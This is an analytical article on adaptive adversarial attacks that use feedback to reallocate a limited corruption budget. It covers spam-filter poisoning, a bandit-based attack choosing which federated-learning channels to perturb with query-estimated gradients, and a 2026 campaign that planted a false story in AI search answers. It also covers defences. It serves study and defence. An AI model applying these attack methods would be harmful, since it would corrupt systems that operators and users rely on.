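# Adaptive adversarial attacks that reallocate a limited corruption budget using feedback

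## What an attacker with feedback and a limited budget can do

Machine-learning systems depend on data that their operators do not fully control. A spam filter learns from user reports, a shop's recommendation model learns from clicks and ratings, and a bank may score a loan applicant using figures that other companies send over a network. Someone who controls part of that data can change it to change the system's output. Researchers call this data poisoning when the changed data are used for training, and they use the term adversarial examples for changed inputs that make a trained model err.

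An attacker can act once or in rounds. In each round it chooses components, corrupts them, observes some result and uses it to make the next choice. A component is any unit the attacker can corrupt, such as a training example, a user account or a sensor channel. The set of components corrupted in one round is the corruption pattern, and a corruption budget limits how much the attacker can corrupt. Feedback is whatever the attacker learns about the effect of its corruption, and can range from a full view of the model's parameters to a single yes or no.

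A mail provider might retrain its spam filter on its users' votes. A spammer with several thousand accounts uses some of them to mark the spammer's own messages as "not spam". After the next update, the spammer sends a few test messages and checks whether they land in the inbox or the junk folder. If votes from old accounts seem to move the filter more than votes from new ones, the spammer uses old accounts in the next round. A small share of the data can be enough to do harm. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

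At prediction time the model no longer changes, and the attacker works on its inputs. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied one such attack in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many clients train or run one model together while each keeps its own data. In the horizontal form, clients hold the same features for different samples, as when hospitals take the same measurements on different patients. In the vertical form, clients hold different features of the same samples. For instance, a bank knows an applicant's repayments and a shop knows the same person's purchases. To make a prediction in the vertical form, each client condenses its features into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends it to a server. A model on the server combines the embeddings into a prediction, which the server returns to all clients.

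The attacker in this study sits between the clients and the server and can alter the embeddings on some of the channels connecting them. One possible aim is to get a loan approved for an unqualified customer. The attacker alters the embeddings on certain channels for a batch of applications, computes the attack success rate (here, the share of attacked applications that get the answer it wants) and may switch to other channels for the next batch. It can also adjust its changes within a batch, because the server accepts a limited number of repeated queries on the same sample to make up for lost transmissions.

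### Budgets and the attacker's problem

A budget may limit how many components the attacker can corrupt per round. Yao and colleagues let the attacker corrupt at most C of M clients, reasoning that computing power and bandwidth are scarce. A budget may instead limit the number of rounds attacked, which suits settings where every attack risks raising an alarm. Or it may limit the total size of the changes, so that many small changes can use up as much of the budget as a few large ones.

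Published models often combine or soften these limits. Yao and colleagues also cap how far the attacker can move each number in an embedding, to avoid detection by a simple anomaly detector. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) sets no hard limit but penalizes each change, so the attacker must weigh the penalty against the damage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) replaces the budget with a fixed probability ε that the learner receives a poisoned data point at each step. This is meant to represent a model that learns from the feedback of many users, a small fraction of them malicious. With ε at 1%, about 10 points in every 1,000 come from the attacker, who chooses their contents but not when they arrive.

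In general form, the attacker looks for a policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(S_t,\delta_t)\right], \qquad (S_t,\delta_t)=\pi_t(H_{t-1}),$$

subject to one or more of the limits

$$|S_t|\le C \text{ for every } t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[S_t\neq\emptyset]\le K,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|\le B.$$

Here S_t is the corruption pattern, meaning the components the attacker changes in round t, δ_t is the change it makes to them, and r_t is its reward, for example the attack success rate. H_{t−1} is the record of the attacker's actions and observations through round t−1, and the policy is the rule that turns this record into the next choice. C limits the number of components changed per round, K limits the number of attacked rounds, and B limits the total change. The reward is taken in expectation because the same attack may work on one batch of data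 and fail on the next.

Each choice must depend only on H_{t−1}, so the attacker cannot use knowledge of the future. Zhang and colleagues use the term "clairvoyant" for earlier attacks on sequential learners that assumed the attacker knew all future data.

### What different attackers see

The amount of information available at the moment of choice separates the attackers in this literature.

| Attacker | What it can use when it chooses for round t |
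|---|---|
| Fixed | Only what it knew before round 1; the corrupted set never changes |
| Adaptive | The record of earlier rounds, H_{t−1} |
| Strong adaptive | The record of earlier rounds, plus the current message or action |

Bose and colleagues study an adaptive attacker, which sees the whole history of the model's parameters and uses it to pick the next poisoned point. Zhang and colleagues give their attacker more information. It sees each new data point before deciding what to pass on to the learner, which makes it strong adaptive, although they do not use that term. In an online shop, one of the settings they consider, the attacker would read each customer's data before the model receives it. Such an attacker can save its budget for the items where a small change does the most damage. Since an attacker can always ignore information, the best strong adaptive attacker does at least as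 well as the best adaptive one with the same budget, and the best adaptive attacker does at least as well as the best non-adaptive one.

Theorists of online learning make a similar distinction in slightly different terms. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call an adversary oblivious if the loss it imposes in a round does not depend on the learner's earlier actions, and adaptive if it may depend on all of them. An oblivious adversary can still act differently in every round, as long as it does not react to the learner. An attacker that rotates through the clients of a federated system in a preset order is therefore oblivious, but not fixed in the table's sense. If a defence withstands a fixed attacker but fails against an adaptive one, it may have failed simply because the corrupted set changed. Determining how much the feedback contributed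 requires a comparison with an attacker that changes the set at random.

"Adaptive attack" can also mean an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, typically to test whether the defence survives an opponent who knows how it works. This meaning is probably the more common one in computer security papers. Knowing the defence and reacting to feedback are independent properties. An attacker who knows that a server takes the median of its clients' messages can craft messages to shift the median and send them from the same clients in every round; this attack is adaptive only in the security sense. The attacker of Yao and colleagues has no prior knowledge of the server's model or the test data, and reacts to results. An attacker who knows the defence and also watches how it responds has both properties. Below, "adaptive" always means reacting to earlier rounds.

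### Trial and error: bandits and regret

If the system stays the same from round to round, the attacker must learn by trial and error. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player faces several slot machines (arms) that pay out at different unknown rates. The player pulls one arm per round and sees only what that arm pays. Trying an arm with an uncertain payoff gives the player information but may lose money. Yao and colleagues treat the attacker as the player and each corruption pattern as an arm. Arora and colleagues reverse the roles, so that the learner is the player and the adversary sets the payoffs.

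A small example shows how much feedback helps an attacker. Suppose a system has 4 channels and the attacker can corrupt 2 of them in each of 200 rounds, which gives 6 possible patterns. One pattern succeeds 80% of the time and the other five succeed 40% of the time each, but the attacker does not know which pattern is the best one.

An attacker who picks a pattern at random in every round succeeds 46.7% of the time, or about 93 times in 200 rounds. A fixed attacker, who picks one pattern at random and keeps it, has the same average but a much wider spread. This attacker gets about 160 successes if the guess is right, which happens one time in six, and about 80 otherwise. An adaptive attacker can try each pattern 5 times and keep the one that did best. The trials take 30 rounds and produce about 14 successes. If the attacker has found the right pattern, the remaining 170 rounds produce about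 136 more, for a total of about 150. An attacker who knew the right pattern from the start would average 160.

With only five trials per pattern, a 40% pattern can easily look better than the 80% one by luck. If the attacker breaks ties at random, it identifies the best pattern only about 71% of the time. When it picks the wrong one, it ends up with about 82 successes, fewer than by choosing at random throughout. Over both outcomes, the plan averages about 131 successes. Ten trials per pattern raise the chance of a correct choice to about 89%, but they use up 60 rounds, so the average rises only to about 134. Better methods keep revising their choice as results come in, rather than separating testing from exploiting so sharply.

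The usual measure of such methods is regret, the gap between the total reward of the best single arm and the total reward obtained. Yao and colleagues write the expected regret as

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k(T)\,\Delta_k\right],$$

where N is the number of arms, n_k(T) is the number of times the player pulled arm k in T rounds, and Δ_k is how far that arm's average reward falls short of the best one's. In the example, the plan with 5 trials spends 25 rounds on patterns with a shortfall of 0.4 each, so its regret is 10 if it then settles on the right pattern. Random choice has a regret of about 67.

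The benchmark leaves out the attacker who already knows the best pattern, perhaps from having worked for the company. Such an attacker has no regret and gains nothing from feedback. Adapting helps to the extent that the attacker starts out ignorant and has enough rounds left to use what it learns.

The main obstacle is the number of patterns. With 20 channels and 5 to corrupt, there are 15,504 patterns, and trying each one 5 times would take more than 77,000 rounds. Yao and colleagues therefore use a form of Thompson sampling, which tries each pattern about as often as it seems likely to be the best. They restrict it to the patterns that still look competitive.

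### When the attack changes the system

This form of the bandit model assumes that an arm's average reward stays the same however often it is pulled. That is reasonable for a trained model that no longer changes. It fails during training, because each poisoned example changes the model and therefore the effect of the next one. A batch of false votes may not get any spam past the filter today but may still bring the filter close enough to its threshold for next week's batch to succeed. An attacker who judged each round only by its immediate result would give up too early.

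The model for such situations is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward or cost for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that still matters. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the state consists of the learner's current parameters and the incoming data point, and the action is the altered point that the attacker supplies. In Bose and colleagues' version, the state is the parameters alone, and the transition rule includes the chance ε that the poisoned point gets through. Both versions treat poisoning as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the learner over many steps.

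### Attacks outside the laboratory

Spammers have long used feedback against filters, though mainly at prediction time. An article on 150sec describes how they gave each variant of a message its own tracking pixel, a tiny remote image. When the image loaded, the sender knew the message had reached a reader. Without this signal, an evasion attempt often took hundreds of words and could still fail. With it, an attempt took fewer than thirty. In response, mail programs stopped loading remote images automatically, which removed the signal. These spammers changed only their messages, not the filter's training data.

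Poisoning of spam filters is well documented too. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) examined four months of voting data from a large web mail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over and used to vote "not spam" on their own mail. These votes kept the spammers' addresses off the block lists for longer. Evidence is harder to find for the remaining step of the loop, in which the attacker observes the effect of its poisoning and adjusts it.

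The closest case is a lawsuit Microsoft filed in June 2010 over its Hotmail service. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) describes Microsoft's allegation that the defendants opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010), Microsoft also alleged that they joined two of its reporting programmes under false pretences to get detailed data about their own e-mail activity. That would have given them feedback as well as a means of corruption. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that they allegedly moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders, and that an associate then cited the resulting statistics to persuade Microsoft to unblock the mail. These are one party's allegations, and neither Claburn nor MediaPost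 reports that the defendants changed their voting after seeing its effect.

In the same case, Claburn reports, one defendant allegedly sold verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price a million accounts would have cost $15,000, so the limit on components per round was probably loose.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, all by mass reporting of spam as "not spam". These attempts could have come from one group adjusting its method after each failure or from several groups using the same method, and Bursztein does not say which. To limit both an attacker's feedback and corruption budget, the article recommends giving people who probe a classifier as little feedback as possible, delaying that feedback, and capping the share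 of training data that any small group of users can supply.

A more recent campaign took place in June 2026, when members of the Reddit group r/poisonai spread a false story that the US vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies after infecting President Trump, who then also died. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported that the search engine's AI-generated answers repeated the story. Anyone, including the group's members, could check the campaign's progress by typing in a question. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, reports that posts, forged screenshots and comments came first, and that a site posing as a local news outlet later carried a similar story. The site may have been a response to the search engines' answers, but Antipov's account doesn't show this. It is also unclear whether any model trained on the posts, since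 an AI search tool can pick up a false page when it looks for an answer. By August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the answer appeared to have been corrected, and Reddit had taken no action against the group because it regarded the content as satire.

None of these accounts documents a real attacker who changed its poisoning after seeing the effects. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because spammers do not publish their methods and mail providers have good reason not to disclose what works against them. Proof would require comparing records of which accounts voted on which messages with what the spammers knew about delivery at the time, and probably only the providers have the voting records.

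## Learning which components to corrupt

Yao and colleagues have built an attacker in the laboratory that changes its targets after seeing results, although it attacks only predictions, not training. Earlier attacks on vertical federated systems altered the same client's messages throughout. If clients differ in how much they influence the server's model, an attacker that can corrupt only two of seven channels may use its whole budget on two that have little effect on it.

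### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker is a third party who can read, replay and alter messages. It does not know the models or the embeddings on channels it does not corrupt, but it sees the server's answers. Each answer gives a probability for every class, for example 0.7 for "reject" and 0.3 for "lend", and the attack depends heavily on these probabilities.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label, such as "lend", and tries to make the model assign it to samples that would otherwise be labeled differently. In an untargeted attack, the attacker picks a label and tries to make the model assign any other label to samples that would have received it. With only two labels, the goals are the same because avoiding one label means obtaining the other.

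For each sample, the attacker may change each number in the embeddings it controls by at most a fraction β of the range between the smallest and largest of those numbers. If the numbers run from −1 to 3 and β is 0.3, each number may change by at most 1.2.

In round t the attacker picks a corruption pattern S_t and perturbs a batch of B_t samples. Let δ_i be the change to sample i, and A the share of the batch on which the attack succeeds. The problem is then

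$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_T}\;\frac{1}{\sum_{t} B_t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_t\left[\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{B_t}} A(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{B_t};S_t)\right]\right]$$

subject to

$$|S_t|=C,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\beta\,(ub_i-lb_i),$$

where ub_i and lb_i are the largest and smallest numbers in the embeddings under attack. The expectation E_t averages over the chance events of one round, and the outer expectation over the whole attack. Dividing by the total number of samples has no effect on which choices are best. The formula requires exactly C channels, although the threat model allows fewer. In principle this costs the attacker nothing, since it can corrupt a channel and then leave its numbers as they were.

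The attacker has two maximisation problems. The outer problem is to choose a pattern for each round, and the inner problem is to find the best perturbations given that pattern. The attacker can solve the inner problem without considering other rounds, because the model stays the same, every batch is new, and the search for each sample's perturbation starts from zero. Rounds affect one another only through what the attacker learns.

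### Crafting the perturbation

For the inner problem, the attacker needs a loss, a number that shows how far the server's answer is from the one it wants. In a targeted attack this can be the cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the target label a higher probability. An attacker who knew the model could compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the embeddings the opposite way. This attacker can only submit altered embeddings and read off the loss, so it estimates the gradient with a method called natural evolution strategies:

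$$\nabla_{\delta} L(\delta;S)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j\,L(\delta+\sigma u_j;S).$$

Each u_j is a vector of random numbers, σ sets the size of the trial steps and n is the number of queries that go into one estimate. The attacker draws half of the vectors at random and uses their negatives as the other half. For a single pair, u and −u, the formula becomes

$$u\;\frac{L(\delta+\sigma u)-L(\delta-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}.$$

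If a step along u raises the loss, the estimate points along u, and the attacker moves the other way. Averaging over many pairs gives a usable direction even when an embedding contains hundreds of numbers. The attacker then updates the perturbation, clips it to the permitted range, and stops if the server now gives the answer it wants. With at most Q queries per sample and about n per update, the attacker can make about Q/n updates, or 20 if Q is 2,000 and n is 100.

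Every query is a complete prediction, so it also needs the honest clients' embeddings. Either those clients resend them for each query, or the server stores them. Lost transmissions might explain a few repeated queries, but hardly 2,000.

The success rate from this search becomes the payoff in the outer problem, so the attacker learns which pattern works best for this search method and query budget. A different pattern might allow more damage in principle, but if its embeddings are long, estimating the gradient well may take more queries than the attacker has.

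### Thompson sampling with a shortlist

Each way of picking C of the M clients is one arm of the bandit, so there are N = "M choose C" arms. Picking 2 of 7 clients gives 21 arms, and picking 3 of 28 gives 3,276. An arm's reward in a round is the attack's success rate on that round's batch. This rate varies with the samples and with the random vectors in the search.

In plain Thompson sampling, the attacker keeps a normal distribution for each pattern, centred on the pattern's average reward so far. The distribution's variance is 1/(n_k+1), where n_k is the number of times the attacker has tried pattern k. In every round, the attacker draws one random number from each distribution and plays the pattern with the highest draw. A rarely tried pattern has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets the highest draw and is tried again. With thousands of patterns, these trials take up most of the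 attack.

Yao and colleagues shorten the list with an idea they call the competitive arm. If even the best results of a pattern fall short of what the best pattern achieves on average, the attacker has little reason to try it again. In formal terms, let μ_1 be the mean reward of the best pattern, and let r_k^max(t) be the highest reward that pattern k would produce in t rounds. Pattern k is competitive if

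$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[r_k^{\max}(t)\right]\ge\mu_1.$$

The attacker does not know either side of this inequality, so it estimates both from the results of its past attacks. The algorithm, Thompson sampling with empirical maximum reward (E-TS), works as follows.

1. For the first t_0 rounds, the warm-up, the attacker runs plain Thompson sampling over all patterns.
2. In each later round, it looks at the patterns it has tried at least (t−1)/N times, which is the average number of trials per pattern. The one with the highest average reward is the leader. The condition keeps a pattern with one lucky result from taking the lead.
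3. For each pattern, it averages the record, meaning the highest reward so far, over that pattern's trials. It shortlists every pattern for which this figure is at least the leader's average reward.
4. It runs Thompson sampling on the shortlist, attacks with the winning pattern and updates that pattern's figures.

If r_{k,1}, r_{k,2} and so on are the rewards of pattern k in order, the figure in step 3 is

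$$\hat\varphi_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\max(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,j}).$$

For example, suppose there are three channels and the attacker can corrupt two of them, which gives three possible patterns. The warm-up lasts six rounds and happens to try each pattern twice.

| Pattern | Success in its two trials | Average | Averaged record φ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 0.6, then 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
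| {1,3} | 0.8, then 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| {2,3} | 0.3, then 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The record of {1,3} stood at 0.8 after both trials, which gives 0.80. That of {1,2} stood at 0.6 and then at 0.8, which gives 0.70. (Had the same two results come in the opposite order, the figure would have been 0.80, a slightly odd feature of the method.) The next rounds might go like this:

| Round | Leader and its average | Shortlist | Numbers drawn | Played | Success |
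|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | {1,2}, 0.70 | {1,2}, {1,3} | 0.45, 0.90 | {1,3} | 0.4 |
| 8 | {1,3}, 0.57 | {1,2}, {1,3} | 1.05, 0.62 | {1,2} | 0.9 |
| 9 | {1,2}, 0.77 | {1,2}, {1,3} | 0.81, 0.39 | {1,2} | 1.0 |
| 10 | {1,2}, 0.825 | {1,2} | none needed | {1,2} | 0.7 |
| 11 | {1,2}, 0.80 | {1,2}, {1,3} | … | … | … |

In round 8, the average number of trials is 7/3. Pattern {1,3} leads despite its lower average because it is the only pattern with more trials than that. In round 10, the average of {1,2} has risen above 0.80, so {1,3} drops off the shortlist. It returns in round 11, when a weaker result pulls the leader's average down to 0.80. Pattern {2,3} could return only if the leader's average fell to 0.30.

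### The regret bound

For E-TS, Yao and colleagues state the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)]\le D\cdot O(\log T)+(N-D)\cdot O(1),$$

where D is the number of competitive patterns. Each competitive pattern other than the best costs the attacker a number of trials that grows with the logarithm of T, so that going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds only doubles it. Each of the other N−D patterns costs a number of trials that stays below some constant however long the attack lasts. For plain Thompson sampling, Yao and colleagues give N·O(log T). With 21 patterns of which 3 are competitive, only 3 would contribute to the logarithmic growth, compared with 21.

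The constants are large, however. According to the proof, the attacker tries a non-competitive pattern after the warm-up at most

$$\frac{2N}{\tilde\Delta^2}+\frac{2}{\tilde\Delta^2}+\frac{4N}{\Delta^2}$$

times, plus one further term. Here Δ is the gap between the pattern's mean and the best one's, and Δ̃ is the gap between its expected record and the best one's mean. With 21 patterns, Δ = 0.2 and Δ̃ = 0.1, this comes to 6,500 trials for a single poor pattern, while the experiment with 21 clothing-image patterns lasted 750 rounds. At that length the bound says nothing about how well the attack will do.

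D also depends on the attack's length and batch size. Suppose a pattern succeeds on 30% of samples, independently across samples, and the attack runs for 750 rounds. With batches of 128, the pattern's expected record, averaged over the rounds, is about 42%, so it counts as competitive unless the best pattern has a mean above that. With batches of 16, the figure is about 64%. If the attack runs long enough, even a poor pattern will eventually succeed on an entire batch, so in the limit almost every pattern is competitive.

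A more serious problem is that an attacker with a fixed-length warm-up can permanently discard the best pattern, so the bound cannot hold in general. Suppose one pattern has a success rate of 0.9 in 80% of rounds and 0.1 in the rest, which averages 0.74, while a second always has 0.5. The warm-up tries each pattern twice. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, both trials of the first pattern give 0.1. Its average is then below the leader's 0.5, so it leaves the shortlist. It never returns, because the attacker no longer tries it and its record can't improve, while the second pattern's record stays at 0.5. The attacker therefore loses 0.24 per round in 4% of attacks, or 0.0096 per round on average. This average loss grows linearly over the attack and eventually exceeds any multiple of log T.

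The proof rules this out with a lemma stating that the attacker almost always gives the best pattern at least its average share of trials. The lemma relies on an upper bound on the probability that the attacker passes over the best pattern in a given round. For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is always greater than 2, so it does not limit the probability, and the proof's next inequality requires the bound to be below 1.

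The risk shrinks quickly with more warm-up trials. If the warm-up in the example tried each pattern ten times, the attacker would lose the best one only if its first six trials all gave 0.1, which has a chance of about one in 16,000. Four later results of 0.9 would then raise its averaged record to at most 0.42. A warm-up that lengthens with log T would probably restore a logarithmic bound, but it would also give the poor patterns a growing number of trials, so E-TS would improve on plain Thompson sampling only by a constant factor. The support for E-TS is therefore experimental rather than theoretical.

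### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets and repeated each experiment 10 times. Credit and Real-Sim are tabular datasets, and Credit contains payment records of bank customers in Taiwan. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs of vehicles and animals. In both, each client holds a strip of every picture. In Caltech-7, each of six clients holds a different set of features computed from the same photograph, and in IMDB each holds some sentences of a film review. The attacker corrupted two clients at a time.

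| Dataset | Clients | Patterns | Warm-up rounds | Warm-up rounds per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7 | 21 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Real-Sim | 10 | 45 | 50 | 1.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 7 | 21 | 80 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 28 | 80 | 2.9 |
| Caltech-7 | 6 | 15 | 80 | 5.3 |
| IMDB | 6 | 15 | 40 | 2.7 |

(The paper gives Credit six clients in one place and seven in another. The plots include a client 7, so seven seems right.)

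The attacker could send up to 2,000 queries per sample, and each run lasted 30 test epochs of 20 to 30 rounds. The comparison included four other attackers. One used the best pattern throughout, a second picked a random pattern before the start and kept it, a third picked a new random pattern each round, and the fourth used plain Thompson sampling.

E-TS reached success rates of 38–99% in targeted attacks and 41–99% in untargeted ones, depending on the dataset. On every dataset, E-TS and plain Thompson sampling both approached the success rate of the best pattern, but E-TS did so sooner. The attacker that used a new random pattern in every round had a steady, lower success rate, and the gap between it and E-TS shows how much feedback contributes. This gap varies a lot by dataset. In the targeted attack on FashionMNIST, all the plotted success rates lie between roughly 26% and 40%, while the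 plot for Credit runs from 20% to 100%.

As the bandit model implies, none of the adaptive attackers did better than the fixed attacker who started with the best pattern.

Plain Thompson sampling may be a weak competitor here. After two trials, its distributions have a standard deviation of 0.58. A success rate of 50% measured on 128 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.044, and the average of two such measurements about 0.031. The distributions are therefore roughly 18 times as wide as chance variation between samples would make them, so plain Thompson sampling keeps testing patterns it could already have ruled out. Part of the advantage of E-TS may come from correcting this. The baselines did not include a version of Thompson sampling that used the actual variation of the rewards, which would show how large that part is.

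#### The length of the warm-up

The regret analysis assumes that the warm-up tries every pattern at least twice. This was impossible for Real-Sim, because trying 45 patterns twice takes 90 rounds and the warm-up had 50. The other five warm-ups were long enough, but Thompson sampling does not go through the patterns in turn, so it may have tried some of them only once or not at all.

On FashionMNIST, a warm-up of 20 rounds was too short for 21 patterns, and E-TS settled on one that was not the best. With a warm-up of 200 or 1,000 rounds, its advantage over plain Thompson sampling shrank. Runs on this dataset lasted only 750 rounds, so an attacker with a 1,000-round warm-up never finished it and effectively used plain Thompson sampling throughout.

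In simulations with 100 artificial arms, a 150-round warm-up again ended on the wrong arm, while a 200-round warm-up gave fast and stable results. With fewer than 2N rounds, most arms had a single trial and some had none. Yao and colleagues recommend between 2N and 5N rounds. Real-Sim, with 1.1N, is well below that range.

They also followed the choices in one attack on FashionMNIST. The shortlist soon shrank to a single pattern, the wrong one. As more results came in, that pattern's average fell until others qualified again, and after 140 rounds the attacker consistently chose clients 1 and 7. Plain Thompson sampling was still trying different patterns at that point. The recovery worked like the return of {1,3} in the small example, and it depends on the lost pattern having at least one reasonably good result on record.

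#### Larger numbers of patterns

Yao and colleagues also divided the clothing images among 16 or 28 clients, in four tests with 120, 378, 560 and 3,276 patterns. E-TS outperformed random choice and plain Thompson sampling in all four, and its lead over plain Thompson sampling grew with the number of patterns.

The result for the largest case is hard to explain from how the algorithm works. If each of the 35 epochs in the plot had 25 rounds, as in the main experiment on these images, the attack lasted 875 rounds, and the attacker cannot have tried even a third of the 3,276 patterns. An untried pattern has an averaged record of 0, so the algorithm permanently drops it from the shortlist at the end of the warm-up. E-TS then in effect samples some of the patterns and keeps the best of them. This can still be a good attack if many patterns are nearly as good as the best one, which is likely when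 patterns share clients.

To test still larger numbers of arms, they replaced the real attack with simulated rewards. With 11,440 arms and 100,000 rounds, plain Thompson sampling had trouble finding the best arm, while E-TS settled much faster. But more than 100 arms had a mean reward within 0.01 of the best, so an attacker who landed on any of them would lose almost nothing. The simulation shows that a shortlist saves time when good arms are plentiful, but it is a weak test of finding a single good pattern among thousands of poor ones.

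#### Queries, perturbations and defences

More corrupted clients, more queries and larger perturbations all raised the success rate, although raising β above 0.3 helped little in the targeted attack on FashionMNIST. Yao and colleagues also counted how many queries an attack needs to succeed on half the samples. Attacks needed fewer queries when more clients were corrupted, and more queries with 10 clients than with 7, because each client then holds fewer features. Attacks on a deeper server model needed fewer queries than attacks on the standard one, unless the deeper model also had an extra dropout layer. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

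The last set of experiments tested three defences on FashionMNIST:

- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the embeddings, repeats the prediction 100 times and takes a majority vote.
- Dropout, at a rate of 30%, goes into the server's model after each activation layer.
- Manifold projection passes the embeddings through an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce clean embeddings and therefore tends to remove unusual changes.

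Smoothing, dropout and manifold projection all lowered the success rate of the targeted attack at β = 0.3. Against the untargeted attack at β = 0.1, smoothing and dropout made little difference, while manifold projection cut the success rate by 35–72%. Some attacks still succeeded despite the defenses.

These defences target the perturbation but don't address the choice of clients. If a defence weakens all patterns by a similar amount, the attacker can still find the strongest one. No experiment limited the feedback, for instance by returning only the label or allowing only a few repeats per sample, though either measure would directly hinder the inner search. Authenticated encryption between clients and server would be a more basic obstacle, because a third party could not read or alter the embeddings in transit without compromising an endpoint.

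### Patterns that share channels

E-TS treats {1,2} and {1,3} as unrelated arms, although both include channel 1, so a result for one pattern doesn't change the attacker's estimates for the others. If the channels' effects were additive, this would waste a lot of information.

Suppose an attacker can corrupt two of four channels, and corrupting {1,2} succeeds 30% of the time, {1,3} 50%, {2,3} 40% and {1,4} 25%. If the effects add up, channels 1 to 4 contribute 20, 10, 30 and 5 percentage points. The attacker can then predict 15% for {2,4} and 35% for {3,4} without trying either. With 28 clients corrupted three at a time, 28 such contributions would determine all 3,276 success rates, and each trial would provide information about three of the contributions.

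Bandit theorists call problems of this kind combinatorial. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) considers a player who pulls several arms at once, sees only the average of their rewards, and tries to find the best single arm within a fixed number of trials. Pulling more arms at once tests more of them but gives less information about each, and the paper reports cases where its method does worse than pulling one arm at a time. Yao's attacker similarly receives a single number for a whole pattern, but it is looking for the best set and also cares about its success during the search.

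The bigger difference is that the effects of corrupting several channels may not be additive. The server's model is a neural network, and two clients may hold overlapping information. Corrupting either one would then achieve nothing, while corrupting both would change the prediction. An attacker who assumed additive effects would underrate that pair. The attacker could add a term for every pair of clients, which with 28 clients means at most 406 unknowns, still far fewer than 3,276. It is not known whether this would find good patterns faster than E-TS, but it would be fairly easy to test because the attack experiments already produce the necessary data.

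### A victim that changes

A retrained server model or a different mix of customers would change the patterns' average rewards, and E-TS would be slow to adapt because it gives all past results equal weight.

Suppose the leader has averaged 80% over 300 rounds and then drops to 30% after an update. A pattern with an averaged record of 45% can rejoin the shortlist only when the leader's average has fallen to 45%, which takes another 700 rounds. A second delay arises because a pattern's averaged record can rise but never fall, so a pattern that did well before the update stays on the shortlist even if it has since become useless.

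The usual remedy is to discount old results. If each round multiplied the weight of all earlier rounds by 0.95, the leader's average in this example would reach 45% after about 24 rounds. But discounting also weakens the evidence about patterns the attacker has not tried lately, so it has to keep testing them, which is wasteful if the victim stays the same.

Defenders can use bandit methods too. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), a participant in a decentralised federated system can audit only some of its neighbours in each round. It treats the choice of neighbours as a bandit problem and uses a geometrically discounted window to count how often it has recently sampled each one. Against such an auditor, the value of a corruption pattern would depend partly on the attacker's past choices, since repeatedly corrupting the same clients could draw more audits to them. Rotating among several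 good patterns might then work better than repeating any single one, and regret against the best single pattern would no longer be the right measure.

When only the component under attack changes, as when an intruder works through the layers of one machine while the others stay as they were, the attacker can use the Gittins index to choose a target. The index gives each component a number that depends only on that component's current state, and the attacker always picks the component with the highest number. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) applies this idea to an attacker choosing which part of a network to attack next. In this setting, the index can be read as the point at which it becomes worthwhile to leave the current part for another. The index requires components to stay unchanged while the attacker works on others, so it would not help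 against a server that retrains on a schedule, where all the patterns change whether or not the attacker uses them.

### Feedback and parties in practice

How well this attack could work in practice depends largely on what the attacker can see. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues examine backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger during training and use it at prediction time. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker sees the server's class probabilities, since the company that runs the model has no obligation to share its output or even tell the other participants what it predicts. They also found that attacks with near-perfect success in the literature did badly on realistic datasets. They did not test Yao and colleagues' attack, but their objection about class probabilities applies to it, because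 its inner search and success rate are both based on probabilities that the server sends to every participant.

The outer level of the attack needs much less feedback than the inner level. One number per batch is enough. For example, someone who submits loan applications can count how many the bank approves without seeing any probabilities. The inner level needs up to 2,000 probability vectors for each sample. If a pattern succeeds on 40% of a batch of 128 samples, the attacker uses all 2,000 queries on each of the other 77. That comes to 154,000 queries in one round and more than 12 million over a warm-up of 80 rounds, which an operator would surely notice.

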